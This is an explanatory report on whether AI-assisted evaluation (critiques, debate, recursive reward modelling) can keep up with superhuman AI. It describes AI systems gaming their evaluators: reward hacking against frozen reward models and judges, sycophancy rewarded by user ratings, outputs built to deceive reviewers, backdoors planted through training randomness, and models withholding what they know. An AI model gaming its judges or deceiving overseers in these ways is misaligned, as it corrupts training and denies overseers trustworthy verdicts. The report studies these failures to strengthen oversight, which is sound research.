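# Whether AI-assisted evaluation can keep pace with superhuman AI systems

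## The problem of judging work that exceeds the judge

AI-assisted evaluation means giving people who judge an AI system's work help from another AI system, usually written comments that point out flaws. Interest in it arose because developers train AI partly by rewarding outputs that people judge to be good, and those judgements become less reliable as the outputs become harder to check. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. AI helpers should improve as AI improves, but it is less clear that the judgements people reach with their help will improve fast enough.

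### How human judgements train an AI system

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing agents to do things, such as a backflip, that people can recognise but can't easily write a scoring formula for. A person watched two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. The agent being trained, known as the policy, then adjusted its behaviour to raise its score from the reward model.

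The reward model works by assigning each clip a number. If clip A scores r(A) and clip B scores r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score behaviour that no person has looked at, so the method takes little human effort. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach the backflip.

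Chatbot developers use the same loop on text and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They give the model a prompt, score its responses, and update it to make high-scoring responses more likely. In a newer variant, an AI model supplies the scores. The evaluator is whoever gives the verdict that counts. This is usually a person, but many experiments use a weaker AI model instead and call it the judge.

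Evaluators' random mistakes do little harm because they largely cancel out over many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. But when a mistake always goes the same way, the reward model learns it along with everything else in the data. Outputs that trigger the mistake then earn more reward, and the policy produces more of them. The training loop can't distinguish outputs that people prefer because the outputs are better from those that people prefer because they missed a problem.

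This happened in April 2025 in a product that millions of people use, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Tests before release had generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

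A small bias in a reward signal can spread beyond the behaviour it was meant to train. Several of OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples that didn't use the personality. People complained about the goblins, which are easy to spot, but an error that readers can't spot could spread in the same way without drawing complaints if a reward signal favoured it.

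Training pushes a policy towards whatever the evaluator rewards, including the evaluator's mistakes. Researchers call this push optimisation pressure. When a policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the evaluation instead of doing the task better, they call it reward hacking. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduces an example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model climbed, while its actual score in the game collapsed. One remedy is to keep collecting human judgements during training, so that people can catch each exploit and mark it down. This works for Atari, where anyone can read the score, but it depends on people being able to recognise the exploit when they see it.

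### Three senses of "superhuman"

People use the word "superhuman" for quite different situations, and only one of them defeats the remedy above.

An AI system may surpass a person only in speed or in the number of subjects it covers. A model can summarise a thousand articles overnight, which no person can do, but a person can still check any one of the summaries in about ten minutes. Checking a sample of them takes only time and money.

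A system may also outperform most experts. This is more troublesome because developers seldom hire the best people in a field to rate outputs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), experienced contractors typically spent about fifty minutes reviewing each piece of AI-written code and still found fewer of the planted bugs than AI models did. A better or more patient reviewer might have found the bugs they missed. Some feats that no person can perform are also easy to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, which anyone can see succeed or fail even if no human could operate the robot's controls.

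The hard case is work that no person can check unaided. Irving and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, an AI system that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Only a player of roughly equal strength could tell how good its moves are. Leike and colleagues add that a person may be unable to judge an outcome because it is very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a corporate network. The effects may also be delayed, as with the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. Some recent AI-written mathematical proofs are too long for anyone to read, though computers can check them.

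"Superhuman" here means that the work exceeds the ability of the person judging it. The same model can be far ahead of its evaluator on one task and behind on another, so it helps to speak of the capability gap, which is how far the model exceeds the unaided evaluator on a given task.

To measure whether an evaluator is right, researchers need the ground truth, which is the correct verdict from an independent source. When no person can check the work, there is often no such source, so researchers create an artificial gap in knowledge or ability between the judge and whoever did the work or is helping the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people answer questions about a story they weren't allowed to read, with help from others who had read it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026)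 had a smaller AI model judge a larger one on mathematics problems with known answers. Both studies could measure their results because the correct answers were known, but this also means that most of the evidence comes from stand-ins for the situation people worry about, where no one can check the work.

### Ways of helping the evaluator

Suppose a programmer asks an AI model for a function that opens only files inside a directory called "/safedir". The model writes code that checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". A reviewer is about to approve the code when a second AI model comments that the check is insecure, because someone could give another directory a similar name. The reviewer realizes that a path into "/safedir-old" would pass, and rejects the code. McAleese and colleagues give this bug and a comment much like this one as an example of the output of CriticGPT, a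 model that OpenAI trained to review code.

The comment is a critique, a written statement of a specific flaw in an output. The model that wrote it is the assistant, which is often a copy or close relative of the policy. The reviewer still gives the verdict, and didn't have to trust the critique because the flaw was plain once the critique pointed to it.

Critiques are the simplest form of help, and researchers have proposed more elaborate ones. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues introduced, people first train an agent on a task they can judge alone. That agent then helps them judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. To train an AI novelist, for instance, Leike and colleagues suggest first training assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace the characters' development, since each of these tasks is simpler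 than writing a novel. With each stage, the assistants do a larger share of the evaluation, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes at one stage grow into larger ones at the next.

Debate puts two AI players in front of an evaluator and rewards each for winning. In the version that Irving and colleagues proposed, both players answer a question and then take turns making short statements. For example, if the question is where someone should go on holiday, one player might say Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first player points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The evaluator doesn't have to survey every destination, because each player has a reason to bring up whatever damages the other's case. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.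 Recent experiments often use a simpler format. In Kenton and colleagues' version, one player writes a solution, and the other argues that it is wrong and receives whatever share of the reward the first player doesn't win.

Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a baseline for debate. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the expert but hears from no one else. They meant it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a model learns to sound truthful to people who can't tell whether it is. If debate does no better than consultancy, adding a second expert to argue the other side doesn't help the judge.

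### What "keeping pace" means

In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers describes the worry as two curves that cross at the point where AI models' ability to produce work overtakes people's ability to supervise it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets an ambitious standard for avoiding that point, which is that feedback on a superhuman output should be as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons the system produced it.

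In this report, AI-assisted evaluation keeps pace if its verdicts stay accurate enough, as the system being evaluated improves, to train that system or approve it for use. The accuracy required depends on how much harm a wrong verdict could do, so approving a system that runs a power grid requires more accuracy than training one that writes holiday itineraries.

AI assistance can improve evaluators' judgments and still fail to keep pace with the models they judge. Suppose unaided evaluators judge 90% of one model's outputs correctly, and an assistant raises that to 95%. With the next model, they judge 70% correctly alone and 80% with an assistant. The assistant's contribution has doubled from five points to ten, but assisted accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80%. Comparing assisted with unassisted evaluators at one level of model capability can show that assistance is useful, but researchers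 have to repeat the comparison with stronger models to show that it keeps pace.

High measured accuracy also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will be reliable in training. Most studies measure accuracy on a fixed set of outputs, which researchers collect once and show to every evaluator, but outputs change during training. If an evaluator judges 95% of a fixed set correctly, training will move the policy towards outputs like the 5% it misjudges if those outputs earn more reward than honest work does.

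In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a small language model to solve school arithmetic problems, rewarding it when a model six times its size judged its solutions correct. The judge did not see the answers and stayed unchanged throughout training. It accepted about 27% of the wrong solutions before training and 86% late in training. The small model's accuracy on fresh problems fell from 33% to 25%, whereas the same training with the true answers as the reward left it at 32%. In a related run with larger models, the judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

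These models are tiny by current standards and the judge worked without an assistant, so the figures don't measure how much assistance helps. But they do show that accuracy on a fixed set can badly overstate accuracy under optimisation pressure. Kenton and colleagues add that without an answer key, developers can't see when a policy stops improving and starts to exploit its judge, so they can't simply stop training in time.

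The most direct test would be to train one policy on assisted verdicts and another on unassisted ones, then compare their work. McAleese and colleagues considered this for CriticGPT but found it too expensive. They instead assumed that data from contractors who catch more bugs would train a better policy, and acknowledged that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own.

### The links that have to hold

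For a critique to turn a wrong verdict into a right one, several things have to go well in a row. If each of four steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the rest, about a third of the flaws still get through. The steps are these:

1. The assistant notices the flaw. If the assistant is a copy of the policy, it may share the blind spot that produced the flaw to begin with.

2. The assistant states the flaw in a form that a person can follow. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that their models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at putting the flaw into words. The difference is known as the discriminator–critique gap.

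3. The evaluator can confirm the flaw. A flaw that passes this test, like the one in the file-opening code, is a verifiable flaw. Assistants also report flaws that don't exist, and CriticGPT did so more often than human reviewers. An evaluator who can't tell real flaws from imaginary ones has to guess whom to believe, and the way the help is presented affects the guess. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its explanation, its confidence and its verdict. Their trust was better placed when they saw only the search results and evidence.

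4. The confirmed flaws are the ones that matter. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, help from the model led people to find more flaws of every severity, but the largest increase was in minor ones. An evaluator can confirm a dozen small faults and miss the one that should have decided the verdict. Leike and colleagues saw the same danger in dividing an evaluation among several assistants: if nobody assesses some aspect of the work, training can push that aspect in any direction at all.

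## Whether checking is easier than producing

When a person judges an AI model's work with help from an equally capable model, the two need some advantage over the model that did the work. One possible advantage is that judging work takes less ability than producing it. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gives this as a main reason to expect assisted oversight to work. Jan Leike was then head of alignment at OpenAI and had earlier helped introduce recursive reward modelling.

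Suppose the assistant is a copy of the policy. If judging work took as much ability as doing it, the person and the assistant together would have only just enough ability to judge the policy's work, and a policy that improved slightly faster than its assistant would produce work they couldn't judge. If judging takes less ability, an assisted person can supervise a model that no unaided person could. Recursive reward modelling needs judging to be easier than doing at every stage. Leike doesn't expect this to remain true as tasks keep getting harder, but he expects it to hold long enough for people to supervise AI systems doing useful safety research.

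Critiques rely on the narrower claim that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike gives the example of a large body of AI-written code. Few people could find all its bugs, but if a second model identifies a faulty line and an input that triggers the fault, a programmer can check it.

### Leike's cases

The most precise case comes from computer science. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. One such problem is whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to "true" or "false" so that the whole formula is true. Checking a proposed set of values only requires filling them in. Finding one that works may be much harder, since a formula with 100 variables allows 2^100 choices, or about 10^30. Most computer scientists believe that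 no method can solve every problem in NP quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the more familiar example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but little time to check.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. NP's definition also requires short proofs only for "yes" answers. One set of values that makes a formula true proves that it can be true, but there may be no short proof that it can't be. Similarly, in code review, a single input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but proving that it has no bugs takes a longer argument.

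Leike's everyday examples involve a similar selection. A sport is only worth watching if most of the audience can tell who is winning but few people can play well, so the sports that attract audiences are easy to judge. Even then, spectators can often judge the result more easily than the play. Leike concedes that a chess position can be difficult to evaluate, though anyone who knows the rules can see who won.

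Leike also gives the example of consumer products. It is far easier to compare two smartphones than to build a better one, even for vague qualities such as how pleasant the phone is to hold. Leike contrasts smartphones with nutritional supplements, which buyers can't assess without expensive laboratory equipment. Many supplements lack the ingredients or benefits their makers claim, and some contain contaminants. Buyers reward the qualities they can perceive, much as evaluators do when training AI systems.

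Employers, too, spend much less effort judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. Leike argues that if those judgements were worthless, promotions and firings would be random, and companies would gain nothing from performance reviews. This is a good argument that the judgements contain some information, but it doesn't show that they contain enough to train a system that adapts to every mistake in them.

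### Agreement and accuracy in peer review

Leike uses figures from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to argue that academic research is easier to evaluate than to produce. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). When the organisers had separate committees review the same papers, the committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for a special presentation. By comparison, people who rated outputs for OpenAI agreed with one another about 70–80% of the time.

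Chance could produce much of that 77%. If the two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would both accept about 6% and both reject about 56%, and so agree on 62.5%. At the same acceptance rate, 77% agreement is better than chance, but it means each committee would accept only 54% of the papers the other accepted.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If each paper has a correct verdict, one committee must be wrong whenever the two disagree, so 23% disagreement means an average error rate of at least 11.5%. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate, because both committees can make the same mistake. For example, reviewers from one field may all be impressed by the same fashionable method. Shared mistakes are also more dangerous in training, because they don't cancel out. Leike limits the conclusion to the task of writing a paper that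 gets into NeurIPS, and leaves open whether those papers advance knowledge.

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a map on which Kempe's method failed. Other mathematicians could then confirm the error far more easily than they could have found it. The episode counts against the claim that checking a whole piece of work is easy, but it supports the narrower claim that checking a critique is easier than producing one.

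Saunders and colleagues state this narrower claim as a key assumption of their work on critiques. If critiques are easier to judge than answers, people should agree about them more often, but the labelers in their study agreed about 75% of the time when comparing two answers and no more often when comparing two critiques. This is weak evidence against the assumption, because which of two critiques is more helpful is partly a matter of taste. People might agree more often on whether a particular flaw is real.

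### Where checking is harder

Leike also lists tasks for which the principle fails. People can sign their names in a second, but it is harder to tell a genuine signature from a forgery. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but without the key it is very difficult to tell whether the encrypted data contains a dog. Cryptography also has examples where checking is easier than producing. A digital signature is extremely hard to produce without a secret key, but anyone can verify it.

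Some questions may not break down into easier ones. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking an AI system how to solve climate change. An evaluator may have to ask an assistant complex economic questions to judge the answer, and may then need predictions about the effects of climate change to judge the assistant's answers, which makes the evaluation circular. In the 2023 talk, Leike accepts that evaluators have to divide up the work without this circularity, and that the method probably won't work for some tasks.

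Code is much harder to judge if the evaluator can't run it. Someone who suspects that a program contains a trojan, or could escape its secure environment, has to review the code before running it. Leike suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it, and cites Rice's theorem in support.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it ever does something that some programs do and others don't, such as output a password. So no program, including an AI assistant, can vet every possible piece of code for hidden misbehaviour.

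But evaluators only have to check the code in front of them, not every possible program, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. A program with no loops or recursion, for instance, plainly halts if each of its steps does. Evaluators can insist on programs simple enough to check, or ask for a proof along with the code, and reject everything else. Leike accepts that if the policy's code depends on an unsupported claim, such as that a certain number is prime, the assistant can point out the missing evidence and the developers then have to throw the code away, even if the claim was true.

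Outputs built to deceive the evaluator are a harder problem, because rejecting whatever looks doubtful doesn't catch flaws that look fine. Leike points out that AI systems that play Go better than any human still lose to some simple tricks. A malicious AI system could also plant a backdoor in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training it, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would see nothing wrong with the training code. Leike thinks deceptive work might still be easier to judge than to produce, but most of the cases above can't show this, because they involve people who were mainly trying to do good work. A policy can cause the same problem without intending to deceive, since training rewards whatever gets past the evaluator.

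### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that the main obstacle to delegating work is the ignorance of the person who asks for it. In the comedy sketch that opens the essay, a client wants an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. The client can't see that the request makes no sense. Hiring a better expert wouldn't help, because it takes some expertise to tell experts from charlatans. Trial and error doesn't help either if the client never notices that anything has failed. Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate research to AI to learn more about the subject, and expects even partial knowledge to help.

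In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the argument to household goods. Wentworth expects that close study of most of them would reveal faults that the buyer hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because these faults don't affect sales, companies have little reason to fix them. In the comments, Wentworth describes a product with parts made by 100 workers, where every part has to work. The product launches once and fails, and even afterwards, the worker who made one of the parts can't tell whether that part caused the failure.

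Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, thinks checking is much easier than producing in almost every field. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that they could not have come up with, and verifying that general relativity explains what physicists observe is easier than inventing the theory.

Wentworth and Christiano have argued directly about whether checking is easier than producing. Wentworth offered the counterexample that anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will halt. Christiano compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile barely over six inches would be hard to measure, but the evaluator could ask for a taller one. Wentworth replied that an adversary would look for cases that fool the evaluator, who then wouldn't know to ask.

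Christiano agreed that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere, but argued that AI assistants can do the searching. People then need to be able to confirm a flaw once an assistant has found it. Christiano asked for examples of software vulnerabilities that are really hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. The closest examples were entries to a contest for malicious code that looks innocent, and Christiano found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

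Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any proves little. Christiano replied that researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred, and that in software they can settle a dispute by carrying out the attack. This is a fair reply for software, but a disputed flaw in an economic forecast or a philosophical argument has no equivalent test.

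They also disagree about work that is persuasive but wrong. Wentworth argues that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page research proposals that would look good to an evaluator are good, because being good is a further and very demanding requirement. Christiano objects that this reasoning gives much the same answer however skilled the evaluator is, and that it would imply most proposals by human researchers are bad too. He thinks fooling an evaluator is easier than doing good work if the evaluation is short. With a long evaluation and well-informed critics, he thinks doing good work soon becomes easier, though how soon depends on the kind of work.

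Part of the dispute arises because checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard. In a 2024 essay, Wentworth attributed to Christiano the view that checking is generally easy, which some readers rejected as a misreading. In his own comments, Christiano made the weaker claim that evaluators need only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. Wentworth thinks that is too little when the stakes are high, because one essential property that is hard to check, such as whether a system is deceiving people, is enough to make delegation unsafe. Christiano and Wentworth could both be right. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* suggests that checking may be only slightly easier than producing in debates like the one in 2021 over how suddenly AI would advance, when people couldn't tell which side was right.

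### Establishing the premise task by task

Checking is easier than producing for some kinds of work but not for others. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith says that experiments and formal methods make some AI safety research easier to evaluate than purely conceptual work. Some properties of a single output can also be easier to check than others. Wei observes that anyone can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works, even though writing its code takes a team of engineers years. But using the site for a few minutes won't show whether it is secure. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith adds that evaluation problems also hold back automation in other fields, so companies have commercial reasons to work on them, although mistakes in those fields may matter less.

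So developers have to establish the premise for each kind of work, and ideally for each kind of flaw. In the 2023 talk, Leike proposes a test for this. Researchers take a real AI response and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show each evaluator one version, chosen at random, and record whether the evaluator finds the flaw, with or without an assistant. An audience member objected that evaluators might detect signs of the editing without understanding the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out. The test also covers only flaws that someone knows how to plant, so it leaves out mistakes nobody has thought of yet.

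## The argument that an assistant built from the policy matches its capability

Even if checking work takes less ability than producing it, the amount it takes rises as the policy improves. An assistant that developers trained once and never updated would eventually fall behind. One way to avoid this is to build each assistant from the policy it has to check. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

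1. The assistant shares the policy's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or at least most of its training.
2. So the assistant knows whatever the policy knows, including what is wrong with the policy's work.
3. Developers can train the assistant to tell people what it knows.
4. So whenever the policy becomes more capable, the help that people get improves too.

In this argument, a model "knows" about a flaw if it can reliably tell flawed answers from sound ones, perhaps after some training. The argument fails if the assistant misses the same flaws as the policy, can't describe the flaws it detects, or reports flaws that people can't confirm.

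### Informed oversight

The argument grew out of a problem that Paul Christiano calls informed oversight. Someone who rewards an AI system for its actions needs to know everything the system knows about how good those actions are. Christiano's example is a system that has to produce original art. A judge who sees only the finished painting can't tell whether the system copied an obscure work. If the system looked up other paintings while it worked, the judge can check which ones. But if it memorised a painting during training, the evidence is somewhere in its weights, and the judge would need new techniques to extract it.

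A less informed overseer also wastes the system's abilities. If the system can predict that an unusual plan will work but the overseer can't, the overseer won't reward the plan, and training won't encourage the system to use that prediction. Christiano hoped the overseer would be more capable than the system and have some access to its reasoning.

One possible solution is to make the system explain itself. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses a version in which the system explains every action and earns reward both for the action and for how informative the explanation is. But an honest explanation sometimes makes the action look worse, and then the system loses reward by giving it. A separate assistant whose only job is to find flaws does not have this conflict.

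The 2022 study of critiques by William Saunders and colleagues built its assistant from the policy. They trained a single model to write summaries, judge whether a summary was flawed, write critiques and judge whether a critique was helpful. Because one model did all of these jobs, they expected any information it had about mistakes in its summaries to be available when it wrote critiques. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the longer-term aim as training "equally smart" assistants to point out what people don't notice, including when a model is trying to mislead them.

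### Whether self-critique improves as fast as the work

If checking is easier than producing, a model may recognise flaws in its own work that it failed to avoid. Saunders and colleagues trained a model that found faults in its own summaries. People working alone criticised 54% of the summaries, compared with 78% for people who saw eight of the model's critiques.

The extra criticisms might have been mistaken, so the researchers also asked people to write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other people found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The critiques therefore helped people find real flaws, but people had written those flaws, so the result doesn't show how well a model finds flaws in its own summaries.

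The researchers then compared five models of increasing capability. The share of summaries in which people found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. Some of that rise must reflect better summaries, but some may reflect flaws that were harder to see. To separate the two, the researchers looked only at summaries in which people had found a flaw, and had models of every size critique summaries written by models of every size. A given critic produced helpful critiques less often when the writer was stronger, so the stronger models' remaining flaws were harder to criticise.

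However, when each model criticised its own summaries, the stronger models wrote helpful critiques more often. Their skill as critics had grown faster than the difficulty of criticising their summaries. This is what the matched-capability argument predicts, and the result was encouraging at the time.

It is uncertain how far this finding extends. The models date from 2022, and people needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Results on simpler artificial tasks, such as addition, were less clear. Saunders and colleagues write that they have "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend".

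They also don't know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning, because they trained their models only to imitate human examples. Training a summariser by imitation doesn't particularly favour flaws that critics miss, but reinforcement learning could, if summaries with undetected flaws earned more reward than honest ones.

### Comparing what a model can detect with what it can explain

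The next premise is that developers can train the assistant to say what it knows. To test it, researchers need to compare two skills that produce different things. A discriminator gives a score for how likely an answer is to be flawed, while a critic writes a sentence about what the flaw is. Saunders and colleagues put both on one scale by using each to choose between answers, then measuring the quality of the answers it chose. The procedure, known as best-of-N selection, works like this when N, the number of answers to choose from, is two:

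1. To measure generation (G), the model writes one answer, and people assess its quality.
2. To measure discrimination (D), the model writes two answers and estimates the probability that each is flawed. The researchers keep the answer with the lower probability, and people assess its quality.
3. To measure critique (C), the model writes two answers and one critique of each. People judge whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is. The researchers keep the answer whose critique is less damaging, and people assess its quality.

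One way to measure quality is by win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which people prefer the chosen answer to an ordinary answer from the same model, with ties counting as half a win. Generation scores 50% by definition. The others can score at most 1 − 1/(2N), which is 75% when N is two. In that case, even a perfect selector picks the ordinary answer itself half the time, which is a tie, and a better answer the other half.

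The researchers could then subtract one score from another:

generator–discriminator gap = D − G

generator–critique gap = C − G

discriminator–critique gap = D − C

Suppose a model's flaw estimates lead to a win rate of 62% and its critiques lead to a win rate of 57%. Both help, since both rates are above 50%, but the five-point discriminator–critique gap means that the model can detect some bad answers without giving people a reason to reject them.

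This method has an advantage over measuring how often the model classifies answers correctly. A discriminator could score well on classification just by labeling answers to hard questions as flawed, but that doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

Besides summarisation, Saunders and colleagues tested four artificial tasks in which a program could check both the answers and the critiques. Selecting by discrimination or critique generally improved on a single answer, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The discriminator–critique gap varied by task:

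| Task | What a critique has to identify | Discriminator–critique gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | Something missing, wrong or unclear | Positive |
| 3-SAT (making a logical formula true) | A part of the formula that is still false | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE (reading-comprehension questions) | A wrong answer and the correct one | Negative |
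| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order | Negative |

The gap stayed roughly constant as models became stronger in summarisation, the only realistic task of the five. It may have shrunk in most of the artificial tasks, but it tended to grow for RACE. More capable models were better at both skills, but they showed no general sign of getting closer to explaining everything they could detect.

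### How to read the gap

The comparison behind a negative gap favours critiques, because a person or a program checks each one and throws out the invalid ones. The model can therefore guess at a flaw that it has little confidence in and lose nothing if the guess is wrong, while the discriminator's answers aren't filtered in this way. A negative gap therefore need not mean that a model can explain more than it knows. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the gap would be positive on these tasks too if the model had to judge its own critiques, though they didn't test this.

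Human checking is still an advantage, because an assistant can be useful even when its confidence is low if people can easily confirm the flaws it points out. But it also makes the positive gap for summaries more striking, because the discriminator did better even though people were checking the critic's work.

Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator can use clues such as writing style, so part of that gap may not come from unspoken flaws. If the discriminator recognises the style of someone who often makes mistakes, it can predict that people will criticise the answer even if it has found no flaw for the critic to report.

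The measurement may also miss some knowledge that critiques could reveal. The discriminator learned from people's judgements of which answers were flawed, so it wasn't trained to flag flaws that people consistently overlook. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People would label the vulnerable code as sound, and a discriminator would learn to do the same. A critic might still point out the vulnerability if it could predict that people would recognise the problem once they saw it.

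People selected better answers when they saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, but they still did worse than the discriminator. Using critiques to select the best of four answers worked better than selecting the best of two, but selecting the best of eight may have worked worse than selecting the best of four. The data were noisy, but such a decline would occur if some bad answers drew only mild critiques, because choosing among more answers makes it more likely that one of these is selected.

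Leike, who worked on the study, drew a fairly optimistic conclusion from it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He calls the gap surprisingly small and says his team then struggled to find a clean example of it, even in coding problems they designed for the purpose. He reasons that if models were keeping a lot of knowledge from people, this should be easier to show. He also thinks a model would find it very hard to hide relevant knowledge from a discriminator, because training adjusts the discriminator to use whatever information in the model predicts the label. But he finds it worrying that the gap doesn't shrink as models grow.

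Leike also discusses a case in which an equally capable assistant wouldn't be enough. Suppose an AI system can predict in detail how a new drug affects the body but can't explain its predictions. An assistant with the same knowledge couldn't explain them either, so people would need trials to tell whether the drug was safe, and trials could miss side effects that take many years to appear. Rejecting whatever the system can't support with evidence, as Leike proposes for code, would keep out unsafe drugs but also some good ones. More good drugs would be rejected as the share of the system's knowledge that it can't explain grows.

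### Learning to convince a judge of the truth

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated knowing from convincing more directly. In the main part of their study, they trained a solver and a critic together and found that debate reduced reward hacking. The critic's reward stopped improving fairly early, so they ran another experiment to test whether the critic could do better. They froze the solver, which answered mathematics problems, and trained only the critic, using the correct answers to set its reward.

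In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly judging whether each solution was right. It learned to do this reasonably well, even on problems it hadn't trained on. In the other, the critic had to convince a weaker AI judge, and earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict. It improved at this too, but slowly.

The two rewards aren't directly comparable, so the difference between them doesn't measure a gap the way Saunders and colleagues' method does. But the first version shows that the critic could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain its slow progress in the second. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have rarely changed its mind, but they haven't tested either explanation.

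The task may have added to the difficulty. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct. Exposing a bad step doesn't prove the answer wrong, because faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who finds such a fault may have to solve the problem independently. The critic also had to defend correct solutions, which is harder to do by pointing at one line. Critiques might be more convincing on tasks where a single flaw decides the verdict.

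This is evidence against assuming that an assistant's help grows in step with its knowledge. A stronger assistant may know more but still be of limited help if the judge learns little from what it says. The assistant's knowledge still matters, though. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), cited by Kenton and colleagues, found that debate without any training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers.

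### Shared blind spots

An assistant that could explain everything it knew still couldn't help with mistakes it didn't recognise. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI models' mistakes overlap and whether this affects how the models judge one another.

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because they are both usually right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of the questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measure only the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

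similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. On questions with four options, two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would agree about 81.3% of the time, including the rare cases in which they pick the same wrong option. If two models with that accuracy agreed 90% of the time, their similarity would be (0.9 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it accounts for how confident the models are.

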